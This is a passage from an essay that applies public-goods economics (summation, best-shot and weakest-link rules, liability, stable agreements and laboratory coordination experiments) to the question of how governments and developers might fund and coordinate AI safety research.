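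This also weakens the case for leaving the research to one company, however well funded. Its teams are likely to work with the same models and methods, so several attempts may amount to little more than one. Separate funders don't guarantee variety either, because three governments that each copied the leading laboratory's programme would together make something close to one attempt.

### Whether one payer's stake is large enough

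If a single country valued safety research enough, it might pay for a project close to the efficient size alone. Economists have tried to estimate what the research would be worth.

The best-known estimate comes from Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*. Jones models a society that can give up some consumption today to reduce a one-time risk of extinction about a decade from now. At the optimum, the share of income s that it spends satisfies

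s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

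Jones's fuller baseline also has a risk of 1%. It assumes that research can eliminate half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Since nobody knows these numbers, Jones drew them at random ten million times, with a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The optimum averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, even though future generations have no value in the model. In 33% of the runs the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

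The least certain input is how much risk a dollar of research removes. There is no data on this, and Jones's range covers almost everything from useless to highly effective. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and a government that tried to spend that much on safety research next year would soon run short of researchers. The estimate is evidence that the stakes justify a far larger effort, but it is weaker evidence that more money would reduce risk at this rate.

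The model also doesn't settle who should pay, because it treats society as one person. In the model, spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to be rid of that risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. For a country with a tenth of that economy, whose people face the same risk and value their lives just as highly, a year's GDP eliminates only about a tenth as much risk, so the product falls to 0.3. If that country acts alone and counts only its own citizens' lives, it should spend nothing. Ten such countries acting together would have a product of 3 again, and each should spend 15.8% of its GDP.

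Jones's formula may exaggerate this contrast, because it doesn't make the first dollars of research especially productive. If a few cheap experiments could remove a lot of risk, even a small country would pay for them. But under any formula, a country that pays alone counts only its own share of the lives saved.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what fraction of consumption a planner acting for all humanity would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the danger from an AI that takes over from human decision-makers. The planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and at least 10% even for a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later.

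In the version of their model behind the 87.5%, the fraction follows from a short formula:

1 − exp(−p(ln C + g/ρ))

In this formula, p is the chance of extinction, g is the economic growth from AI (30% a year), ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (3%), and C is today's consumption divided by the level at which life is no better than death. The published result implies that C is about 47,000, which is hard to believe. If C is 50, the answer falls from 87.5% to about 75%. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, although it stays large under quite different assumptions.

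Growiec and Prettner, like Jones, calculate what humanity as a whole should pay. Unlike a planner acting for everybody, real governments can free ride, so the better test is what they have done about a similar danger.

### Asteroid defence as a test case

In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a short response to Jones, Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a better guide to AI than Covid-19, which Jones uses as a benchmark, because asteroid defence is a best-shot good whose benefits cross borders. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the pandemic, but people who stayed at home mainly reduced their own risk, and a government could give the vaccines it paid for to its own citizens first.

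Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024. In 2022, its DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier puts the risk of an asteroid strike fatal to all or a large part of the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that these efforts have halved it. Halving the risk saves about 4,100 American lives over ten years, on average. Even if the total cost was as high as $3 billion, the country spent about $0.75 million per life saved. The comparable figure from Jones is $7.5 million, so the United States spent as if American lives were worth a tenth of the value its own agencies use.

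Public opposition doesn't seem to be the obstacle to asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults said NASA should not work on it.

However, the figure of $0.75 million depends on the guess that the programme halved the risk. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, the implied value of a life would be about $7.4 million, and the United States would have spent almost exactly the benchmark amount. More than half of the risk in Chevalier's calculation comes from asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, and DART's target was far smaller, so the guess may well be too optimistic. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the United States underspends on its own citizens.

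The pattern across countries is stronger evidence. The European Space Agency's Hera mission, which will examine the asteroid that DART hit, cost about $398 million over several years. Chevalier found no meaningful spending by other countries, although an asteroid large enough to end civilisation would kill their citizens too. The best-shot model predicts much the same pattern, in which one or two countries pay a lot and the rest free ride. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even if the United States spent the right amount for its own citizens, it would ignore most of the lives at stake.

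DART and Hera also show how two funders can avoid duplicating each other's work. Europe paid for Hera, a mission to assess how well the American DART spacecraft had worked, rather than building a second spacecraft to hit another asteroid. NASA appointed scientists to take part in Hera.

AI safety may be harder to fund in this way. Engineers know what deflecting an asteroid involves, and astronomers can estimate the probability of a collision, but experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Chevalier doubts that the public could tell whether a government was spending enough on such a risk. By September 2025, when the response appeared, Congress and the President had kept planetary defence spending in their 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

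## When the lowest contribution sets the level

Polio survives partly because Afghanistan and Pakistan have not immunised enough of their people, and while it survives there it can spread anywhere. Vaccinating Canadians twice would not make up for a shortfall in Pakistan. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023), a paper on the pandemic as a public goods problem, uses polio to illustrate the weakest-link rule.

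### Any common level up to C's limit

A, B and C still have values v of 6, 3 and 1 and payoffs of v ln X − x, but X is now the smallest of their three contributions. No funder wants to give more than the others, because the excess buys nothing. Each will match the others up to its own v and then stop. C stops first, at 1, so A and B stop there too, and each has a payoff of −1. (The logarithm makes these payoffs negative. Only the differences between them matter.)

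A common level of 0.4 is also a Nash equilibrium. If A alone gives more, the minimum stays at 0.4 and A has wasted its money, and if A gives less, it lowers the minimum. Yet all three are worse off than at a common level of 1, with payoffs of −5.90, −3.15 and −1.32. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in general, any common level is an equilibrium if it is no higher than the lowest level any contributor would choose for itself.

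The efficient level is higher than all of these. Raising the minimum by one unit takes a unit from each of the three funders, so the efficient level satisfies 10/X = 3, which gives 3.33 each. Total spending is 10, as under the other two rules, but it buys only a third as much of the public good.

Free riding disappears because a funder that gives nothing gets nothing. Two other problems arise, and the first is coordination. A should give 1 only if it expects B and C to do the same. If it expects the lower of their contributions to be 0.4, it should give 0.4. Varian shows that two parties avoid this problem if they act in turn and the second can see what the first has done. The first then gives as much as the less willing party would give, knowing that the second will match it. Governments that act at the same time, or can't observe one another's efforts, have no such assurance. Caparrós and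 Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, warn against assuming that coordination is easy, since laboratory groups often fail at it. Non-binding pledges did help in the experiments in *All It Takes Is One* (2021).

The second problem is that C won't go above 1, so even perfect coordination among the three funders gets them to 1 instead of the efficient 3.33. If the same total value of 10 were spread evenly, so that each funder had a v of 3.33, they would reach the efficient level without any agreement. Under summation, an even spread made things worse. Fifty countries with a v of 1 each supplied only a fiftieth of the efficient amount, whereas under weakest-link they supply the efficient amount, 1 unit each.

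The problem therefore comes from differences between the parties, and a larger group is more likely to contain an outlier. Varian finds that adding parties whose costs vary makes a system more reliable under summation, where the party with the lowest cost does the work, and less reliable under weakest-link, where the party with the highest cost sets the level. If one country in ten is as reluctant as C, the chance of including at least one such country is 27% for a group of three and 88% for a group of twenty.

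### Paying for the weakest member

A can raise the common level by offering to pay for every unit C supplies beyond its first. Each further unit of the common level then costs A two units of money, one for its own contribution and one for C's. A keeps raising the level until its marginal benefit, 6/X, equals 2, which happens at a level of 3. B matches this without a subsidy because 3 is the level it wants anyway.

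| | No help | A pays for C's extra two units | A pays for all three of C's units | Efficient level, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply X | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Payoff to A | −1.00 | 1.59 | 0.59 | 3.89 |
| Payoff to B | −1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Payoff to C | −1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −2.13 |
| Combined payoff | −3.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.04 |

If A pays for two of C's three units, A's payoff rises from −1 to 1.59, and B and C gain as well. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) quotes the economist Simon Vicary's remark that such transfers can "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

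The outcome depends on the terms of A's offer. If A gives C two units of money, C keeps the money and goes on supplying 1, because its preferences haven't changed. If A does two units of C's work without conditions, C stops doing its own share, because the level on its side is already above the 1 it wants. A then has to supply all three units, as in the third column. A still gains, but less, and C does best of all.

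Making C's work cheaper can also raise the level. If C's cost falls from 1 to 0.5 per unit, C is willing to supply 2 units instead of 1, and A's payoff rises from −1 to 2.16 without any gift to C. In *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) likewise find that when contributors don't know one another's costs, lowering the likely costs of even one contributor benefits everyone. This is a reason to fund research into safety methods that are cheap to use, even if the most careful developers would have paid for expensive ones.

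Helping the weakest contributor brings back free riding among the stronger ones. When A pays for C, B's payoff rises by 1.30 even though B contributes nothing to the gift. *COVID-19 Activities* calls such help "shoring up" and concludes that rich countries able to provide it generally face a Prisoner's Dilemma, with prospects worsening as the number of donors or recipients grows. The problem is less severe in the example because A gains enough to pay alone, but A's willingness to help falls quickly as the number of recipients grows. If there are k funders like C, each extra unit costs A 1 + k, so A stops at a level of 6/(1 + k). With two of them the level is 2, and with five it is 1, so A gives no help at all. If A and B shared the cost of helping all five, they would raise the level to about 1.29. The case for pooling under weakest-link is therefore a case for funders to pay jointly for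 other people's work.

### Money or help in kind

C is unwilling to contribute, and giving it money would not change that. But a party that is merely poor would spend part of any extra money on the public good. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, studied whether a donor should give such a party money or do some of its work. In their game, two countries first decide on gifts and then decide how much to contribute at home.

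Lei and colleagues solved a game with the same structure. In a version with simple numbers, countries D and E each get a payoff equal to the money they keep multiplied by the level of the public good. Each will spend up to half its money on the good, so without gifts, half the poorer country's budget sets the level. The table gives the level, followed by the payoffs to D and E in brackets.

| Budgets of D and E | No gift | Best gift of money | Best gift in kind |
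|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 4 (24, 16) | none worth giving | none worth giving |
| 14 and 4 | 2 (24, 4) | 3 (27, 9) | 3 (27, 9) |
| 15 and 3 | 1.5 (20.25, 2.25) | 3 (27, 9) | 3.75 (28.13, 11.25) |

With these payoffs, D gains from giving only if E has less than a third of their combined money. In the second row, both kinds of gift have the same effect. If D gives E 2 units of money, E spends half of it on the good. If D instead does 2 units of the work on E's side, E cuts its own work from 2 units to 1. This is the same neutrality result as before, although here the level of the good depends on the lowest contribution instead of the sum.

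It breaks down when E is very poor. D then prefers to do all the work on E's side, because E would spend half of any cash on other things and had little work of its own to withdraw. According to Lei and colleagues, Vicary and Sandler found that money can leave both countries better off than help in kind if the two are equally efficient producers. Which form is better therefore depends on how the recipient divides its money and on who can do the work more cheaply. Lei and colleagues tested both forms on students, with budgets for which theory predicted no difference. Money worked better when the gap between rich and poor was small, and help in kind worked better when it was large.

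A company that can afford to build a frontier AI model can presumably afford to test it. If it skimps on safety work, the reason is that the work takes time or makes the product worse, so the company is more like C than E. A donor would get little from giving such a company an unconditional grant. The donor would do better to pay for specific work, such as a test the company would otherwise skip, and to check that it was done.

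### What liability can do

In Varian's model, two parties each choose how much effort to put into a shared system. The probability that the system works depends on how their efforts combine, and each party loses something if it fails. Under summation and best-shot, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Under weakest-link, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level, and the other matches it. The law offers an alternative to paying that reluctant party to do more.

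Suppose A and B share a system that works with probability 1 − e^(−X), where X is the smaller of their two efforts. A working system is worth 6 to A and 3 to B, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. B stops adding effort at 1.10, where 3e^(−X) = 1, and the system fails 33% of the time. The efficient effort for each is 1.50, where 9e^(−X) = 2, which would reduce the chance of failure to 22%.

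Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under summation this can work well if the court makes the party with the lowest costs pay, because that party should do all the work anyway. Under weakest-link it backfires. If A must compensate B for every failure, B gets 3 whether or not the system works, so B makes no effort and the system always fails. Making each compensate the other doesn't help either, because it reverses their incentives, so A is now the one who stops at 1.10.

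Varian shows that a negligence rule does work. A court sets a standard of care, here 1.50, and a party is liable only if the system fails and its own effort was below the standard. Below 1.50, B now faces the whole loss of 9 instead of its own 3, so it increases its effort until it reaches 1.50, where it is safe from liability. A reasons the same way. Worse equilibria still exist, but Varian points out that each party also knows from the standard what to expect of the other, which helps them coordinate.

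B's payoff, though, falls slightly, from 0.90 to 0.83, while A's rises from 2.90 to 3.16. Liability makes the reluctant party bear the cost of its own extra care, so someone has to be able to compel that party. A national court can compel companies in its own country, but no court has comparable power over rival governments, so they would have to agree to a standard voluntarily.

### When an agreement holds together

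In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) worked out which voluntary agreements are stable. The members of an agreement choose the contribution level that is best for them as a group, and everyone outside acts alone. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Identical countries need no agreement, as explained above. When countries differ and make no payments to one another, no agreement that raises the level is stable, because it would have to include the least willing country, which is holding the level down and would be worse off inside the agreement than outside. In the running example, if A, B and C agree to contribute 3.33 each, C's payoff falls from −1 to −2.13, so C leaves and the level returns to 1.

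With payments between members, Caparrós and Finus prove that at least one stable agreement always raises the level. The test is whether the group's combined payoff is large enough to give every member what it would get by leaving:

- If A left, B and C would choose a level of 2, and A would get 2.16.
- If B left, it would hold the level to 3 and get 0.30.
- If C left, it would hold the level to 1 and get −1.

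These add up to 1.45. The full agreement produces 2.04, which leaves a surplus of 0.59, so all three can gain by staying. If they split the surplus equally, A pays 1.54, of which C receives 1.32 and B receives 0.21. Without a payment, C's payoff would fall by 1.13, so C would leave if it received less than that.

Whether an agreement lasts depends heavily on who the parties are. Agreements are most stable when the less willing parties have similar preferences and one party wants a much higher level than the rest, because the keen party has a lot to gain and no single recipient needs a very large payment. In one of Caparrós and Finus's numerical examples, three countries that value the good in the proportions 4, 5 and 5 can't sustain an agreement even with payments. If a fourth country that values it at 10 joins, all four can sustain one.

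The agreements that are easiest to sustain tend to achieve the least. In that example, the four countries would have supplied about 8 units without any agreement, and the most enthusiastic of them wanted only about 9. The largest gains come from including a party whose preferred level is far below everyone else's, but that party is also the hardest to keep in the agreement. So a quickly negotiated agreement among AI developers who already take similar safety precautions would be weak evidence of progress. The model is also optimistic in assuming that members do what they agreed to do.

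### Between the minimum and the sum

So far an effort above the minimum has been worth nothing, which is rarely true of real safety work. Cornes and Hartley use a more flexible formula, known to economists as the CES form (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

X = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights w are fixed, and ρ determines how much unequal contributions matter. With three equal weights of 1/3, contributions of 1, 2 and 3 give the following supply:

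| ρ | −∞ | −10 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply X | 1 | 1.12 | 1.64 | 2 | 2.16 | 2.69 | 3 |

At ρ = 1 the supply is the average contribution, which is the sum divided by the number of contributors. Values below 1 describe weaker-link goods, where smaller contributions count for more, and the supply approaches the smallest contribution as ρ goes to minus infinity. Values above 1 describe better-shot goods, and the supply approaches the largest contribution as ρ goes to infinity. Three equal contributions of 2 give a supply of 2 whatever ρ is, while an uneven split of the same total gives less than 2 if ρ is below 1 and more than 2 if it is above 1. For a fixed total, spreading the work evenly is therefore best if ρ is below 1 and worst if it is above 1.

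Cornes and Hartley prove that, under fairly general conditions, weaker-link goods have only one equilibrium. This removes the coordination problem, but free riding returns. Under the strict weakest-link rule, if everyone contributes the same amount and one party cuts its effort by a unit, supply falls by a full unit. Under a slightly softer rule with n equal parties, a very small cut by one party reduces supply by only about 1/n of the cut, so each party is tempted to contribute slightly less.

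The effect is large. If identical parties have budgets of 12 and the same kind of payoff as D and E, the best equilibrium under the strict rule is 6 units each. As ρ falls and the soft rule gets closer to the strict one, the equilibrium approaches 3 units each for three parties and only 1 unit each for eleven. A negotiator who ignored free riding because they assumed a good was strictly weakest-link could make a serious mistake, even if the assumption was almost correct.

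Arce and Sandler reach a similar conclusion in their two-country examples, where each country can supply up to two units. In one of their weaker-link examples, both countries supplying two units is an equilibrium. In another, extra units are worth less, and this equilibrium disappears. Both countries would get 4 if each supplied two units, but either can get 4.5 by cutting back to one. In the only remaining equilibria, one country supplies one unit and the other supplies none, for payoffs of 1 and 3.

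### When any one developer can cause the disaster

Catastrophic risk from AI has its own aggregation rule. Let hᵢ be developer i's hazard, the probability that its systems cause a catastrophe in a given period. If any one developer can cause the disaster and their failures are independent, everyone is safe only if every developer avoids it, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

Suppose that three developers have hazards of 1%, 1% and 10%.

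| | Hazards | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1%, 1%, 10% | 11.8% |
| Both careful developers halve their hazard | 0.5%, 0.5%, 10% | 10.9% |
| The careless developer halves its hazard | 1%, 1%, 5% | 6.9% |

If each unit of safety effort halves a developer's hazard, one unit from the careless developer lowers the total hazard far more than two from the careful ones. Even if the careful developers became perfectly safe, the total would still be 10%. Safety is then a weaker-link good, not a strict weakest-link good, because the careful developers' precautions also lower the total somewhat.

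The comparison looks different when both developers cut their hazard by the same number of percentage points. Cutting the careful developer's hazard from 1% to zero lowers the total by 0.9 points, and cutting the careless developer's from 10% to 9% lowers it by 1.0. These are nearly equal because the total is close to the sum of the hazards when they are small. The careless developer matters more because it has more risk left to remove, and because most precautions probably remove a fraction of a developer's risk rather than a fixed number of points. If the careful developer could remove its last percentage point with little effort, that would be worth doing first.

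The number of developers also matters, which it would not under a strict minimum. Twenty developers with a hazard of 1% each create a total risk of 18%, higher than that of the three in the table, although none of them is careless. Whether the hazards are independent matters less when there are only a few developers. If the three tended to fail together because of a shared flaw, the total would be somewhere between 10%, the largest single hazard, and 12%, the sum.

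The formula also implies that a careful developer has a selfish reason to help a careless one, as A helped C. A developer with a hazard of 1% lowers the total by 0.45 percentage points if it halves its own hazard, and by 4.9 points if it pays to halve the careless developer's. If it cares only about avoiding the catastrophe, it should be willing to pay about eleven times as much for the second improvement.

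## What laboratory experiments show about the three rules

The theory so far assumes that funders calculate what is best for themselves and expect everyone else to do the same. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people, mostly students, to play small public goods games.

### Pairs under all three rules

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, noted that people free ride much less than traditional theory predicts. One possible reason is that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of contributions. They expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

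In their sequential games, one player chose a contribution and the other saw it before responding. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book by the economist David Levine, gives the payoffs for the best-shot version:

| Largest contribution | Benefit to each player | Gain to a player who pays for it alone |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
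| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

If the first player contributes nothing, a selfish second player contributes $3.28. If the first player contributes anything, the second does better by contributing nothing. So the first player should contribute nothing and collect $3.70, leaving the second with $0.42.

With the same payoffs under weakest-link, the first player instead contributes $3.28, the second matches it, and each gains $0.42. Under summation, the second player brings the total to $3.28 whatever the first gives, so a selfish first player again gives nothing. But the players could also split the cost, and if each gives $1.64, each gains $2.06. The same split under best-shot leaves each with only $0.31.

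Harrison and Hirshleifer's sequential games strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When the two players chose simultaneously, outcomes moved only partway to the predicted results. The volunteer's dilemma would lead us to expect this under best-shot.

### Leaving the cost to the second player

Harrison and Hirshleifer's players took turns moving first and didn't know each other's payoffs. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, kept each player in one role for all ten rounds of a best-shot game. When players knew they faced the same payoffs, first movers contributed nothing in the last eight rounds.

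When players knew only their own payoffs, one of them still usually paid $3.28 and the other nothing, but in more than half of these cases the first player paid. As *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* points out, a first player who pays sees the second give nothing and never learns that the second would have paid if the first had not. Similarly, a government that has always funded a line of safety research can find out whether another government would take over only by stopping, which is risky.

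### Unequal stakes and fairness

In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (2002), Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund gave players slightly different stakes. Their 126 students were either Red or Blue and bought units of a public good at 10 cents each. Acting alone, Red would want 9 units and Blue 8, while the efficient supply was 17. Each student played 14 rounds with changing partners. All three games used the same payoff table, and Red moved first in the sequential ones.

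| | Summation, both choose at once | Summation, Red first | Best-shot, Red first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted purchases (Red, Blue) | 9, 0 | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
| Predicted earnings (Red, Blue) | $0.35, $1.25 | $1.14, $0.35 | $1.14, $0.35 |
| Average supply, last five rounds | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Pairs at the predicted outcome, last five rounds | 1% | 17% | 61% |

The prediction based on selfish players fit behavior well under best-shot and badly under summation. When both players chose at the same time under summation, Red was predicted to pay for everything, but the two sides bought similar amounts, averaging 3.9 and 3.3 units in the last five rounds.

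The two sequential games differ only in the aggregation rule, but when Red bought nothing, Blue also bought nothing 31% of the time under summation and only 11% under best-shot. Buying nothing in response cost Blue 35 cents and Red $1.14. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people judge a choice partly by the alternatives the person had. Under summation, Red could have shared the cost and left Blue better off, whereas under best-shot a second contribution would mostly have been wasted, so Blue had less reason to resent Red for not making one.

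I expect this to matter for a single safety laboratory that many countries could fund. When other countries have no way to contribute, the country that runs the laboratory may accept paying for it alone. A common fund lets the others share the cost, and a country that then refuses to pay looks unfair. The paying country might retaliate by cutting its own budget, even if this harms its own interests. No experiment here tested that exact situation, but the difference between 31% and 11% is some evidence for this effect.

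Fairness had a much larger effect on who paid than on how much the players bought. Supply was about 7 units in all three games, less than half the efficient amount. Generosity also achieved little. In the sequential summation game, Red bought 8 or more units 24 times, and Blue's median response was to buy none. Gächter (2009) reports a similar pattern in another two-person summation game, in which second movers were willing to punish free riders but not to reward contributors. A country that funds safety research generously therefore shouldn't count on others to follow its example.

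### Larger groups and the lowest effort

Pairs are the easiest case for weakest-link. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tried groups of 14 to 16. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses effort level 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Any common level is an equilibrium, as in the theory, and everyone prefers the highest. But the lowest effort in the large groups fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7.

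The players all wanted the same outcome and knew the payoffs. They were uncertain only about what the others would choose, as Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. That uncertainty can be enough to deter a player from choosing a higher number. If a player expects everyone else to choose either 6 or 7, choosing 7 instead of 6 gains 10 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 10 cents if anyone doesn't. It therefore pays only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while 14 others acting independently each have to be more than about 95% likely to.

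In a group of five, each of the other four has to be 84% likely to choose 7. So a handful of frontier developers would find coordination harder than a pair would, but much easier than a group of 15 would. Small groups can still fail, though. Knez and Camerer report in *Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory* (1994) that their groups did not often reach the best equilibrium.

### What restores coordination

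Letting players communicate improved the outcome in most studies of coordination games, according to the review in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024). But the effect depends on the form of communication. In some public goods experiments, players could only announce a non-binding number, and this had no net effect on contributions. Communication may also help less in larger groups.

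Another remedy is to let players choose their partners. When Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) did this in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, even large groups reached the highest effort level, because players could drop a partner who contributed too little. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) tested a related rule that excludes the lowest contributor from the benefits. The rule raised contributions quickly when output depended on the group's average effort or on the best effort. Under weakest-link, it made a large difference only if the remaining members received the excluded player's share.

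I doubt that exclusion would work as well for AI safety. In the laboratory, a player who drops a careless partner no longer suffers from that partner's low effort. But companies that expel a careless developer from a shared research programme are still exposed to its models. Expulsion may even make things worse by cutting the developer off from the best safety methods. The threat of expulsion could still work on a developer that badly wants something else the group controls, such as access to processors or customers.

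Incentives can also help. When van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, nearly everyone chose 7, but the lowest effort collapsed again after they restored the cost. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, achieved a more lasting improvement in groups already stuck at low effort. Raising the bonus for a higher minimum increased effort, though large increases worked no better than small ones. Once a group had reached a higher level, cutting the bonus had little effect. A temporary subsidy for safety work might therefore have a lasting effect if developers hold back because they doubt the others will do their part, but it would do less for a developer that never wanted the higher level.

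### When nobody knows how much is enough

In most of these games, players could look up exactly what each contribution would produce. AI developers can't do that, because nobody knows how much safety work is enough to prevent a disaster. Carlsson and colleagues built this kind of uncertainty into an experiment that compared the summation and weakest-link rules.

In the experiment, 580 students in Vienna were put in groups of ten, and each student had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens cost 10 cents each to contribute and the rest cost 50 cents each. Every token contributed paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, each member lost €15. Under summation the threshold applied to the group's total contribution, and under weakest-link it applied to each member's contribution separately.

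The students played once without communicating. They then moved to new groups without learning the outcome. Before playing again, each student made a non-binding pledge and proposed a total for the group. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold in the second round.

| | Known threshold | Slightly uncertain | Very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each member (weakest-link) | 15 | 14 to 16 | 10 to 20 |
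| Threshold for the group (summation) | 150 | 140 to 160 | 100 to 200 |
| Chance of success, weakest-link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Chance of success, summation | 60% | 74% | 50% |

Weakest-link did better than summation when the threshold was known and much worse when it wasn't. Standard theory suggests that wide uncertainty should do more damage under summation. A token costs 50 cents. Under summation, one more token raises the chance of success by at most 1 in 101, which is worth about 15 cents of the €15 at stake. The token also returns 5 cents directly, for a total of about 20 cents. Under weakest-link, if everyone else has contributed 20 tokens, one more token raises the chance by 1 in 11, which is worth €1.36. So high contributions can be an equilibrium under weakest-link but not under summation.

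The theory's prediction was wrong because a few people gave very little. Average contributions hardly changed when the threshold became uncertain. With a known threshold of 15, 99% of the weakest-link players contributed at least 15. With the very uncertain threshold, 17% contributed less than 15 and 5% contributed nothing. If each member has a 5% chance of giving nothing, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one member who gives nothing. In the experiment, 40% of the groups were certain to fail. For a group of three, the chance would be 14%. Under summation, other members could make up for low contributors, and many gave all 20 tokens.

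Pledges made a big difference. Without pledges, only 30% of groups succeeded under either rule when the threshold was known. When the threshold was very uncertain, 2% succeeded without pledges under weakest-link and 37% under summation. Players were more likely to keep their pledges when others had made similar ones. But pledges raised the weakest-link success rate with a very uncertain threshold to only 15%, so they were far from a solution in the case that most resembles AI.

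The summation results are less secure. In earlier experiments with a similar design, Barrett and Dannenberg found that wide uncertainty cut success from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their own players kept their pledges more faithfully, or that practice rounds in the earlier experiments mattered, but they can't be sure. Most of their treatments also had only ten groups, too few to rule out a moderate effect of uncertainty. The small number of groups is not a concern for the weakest-link result, because the fall from 90% to 15% is so large.

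### From students to companies and states

The sums in these experiments were small. Andreoni and colleagues' students earned an average of about $13 each, and punishing Red cost Blue 35 cents. People might be less willing to punish if it cost them more. The best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Andreoni and colleagues cite one study in which people behaved much the same with $100 as with $10, and another in which people playing for high stakes became less likely to reject unequal offers as they gained experience. A government deciding whether to cut a safety programme that protects its own citizens has far more to lose than Blue did, so I expect it to tolerate more free riding.

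The players were also much more alike than AI developers are. Red wanted 9 units and Blue wanted 8, so either could plausibly have paid. If their stakes had been as unequal as A's and C's in the earlier examples, only the player with the larger stake could plausibly have done so. Van Huyck and colleagues' weakest-link players all preferred the highest level and failed only because they doubted one another. Pledges can reassure players like these but won't change the mind of a reluctant party like C.

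Unlike governments, laboratory players also get to repeat the same decision, in this case 14 times with a new partner each time. In Andreoni and colleagues' best-shot game, first players bought 3.7 units on average in the first five rounds and 1.5 in the last five, so they took time to learn to free ride. Without that practice, governments may behave more like players in the early rounds, who were more generous and less predictable.

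The danger of a single low contributor when nobody else can make up the difference probably does carry over, since it depends more on the rule and the number of parties than on the size of the payoffs. Companies and governments have an advantage over most of these players because they can negotiate for months and sign contracts. But a pledge to test a model thoroughly before release is much vaguer than a pledge to contribute 15 tokens, and rivals may have no way to check it, whereas the experimenters' computers recorded whether each player kept their pledge.

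## Which rule fits each stage of AI safety work

Work against polio involves two of the three rules. A vaccine invented in the United States can protect children in any country, so the knowledge of how to make it is a best-shot good. Eradication is a weakest-link good, because the virus has to disappear everywhere. The economist Scott Barrett uses both examples in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Inventing a vaccine and getting it to every child are stages of the same work, and a government that considered only one stage would misjudge how much help it needed from others.

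AI safety work also has stages. Researchers discover a method, testers find out where it fails, engineers adapt it to a particular model, and developers decide whether to use it. If no method is good enough, developers may have to avoid building the most dangerous systems.

### Published mappings

AI Impacts' 2016 blog post *Friendly AI as a global public good* was an early attempt to apply Barrett's types of public good to AI. These types include aggregate effort (another name for summation), single best effort, and mutual restraint, which countries provide by not doing something. The post's example of mutual restraint is nuclear non-proliferation.

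*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviews the literature on cooperation on AI and finds that most of it makes little use of relevant social science. According to de Neufville's summary of the paper (2021), two important questions are whether success depends mainly on a single actor or on contributions from many, and whether the actors' interests converge, as when companies settle on a common platform, or diverge, as in a dangerous race. The second question matters here because people's willingness to contribute can differ greatly between two goods that follow the same aggregation rule.

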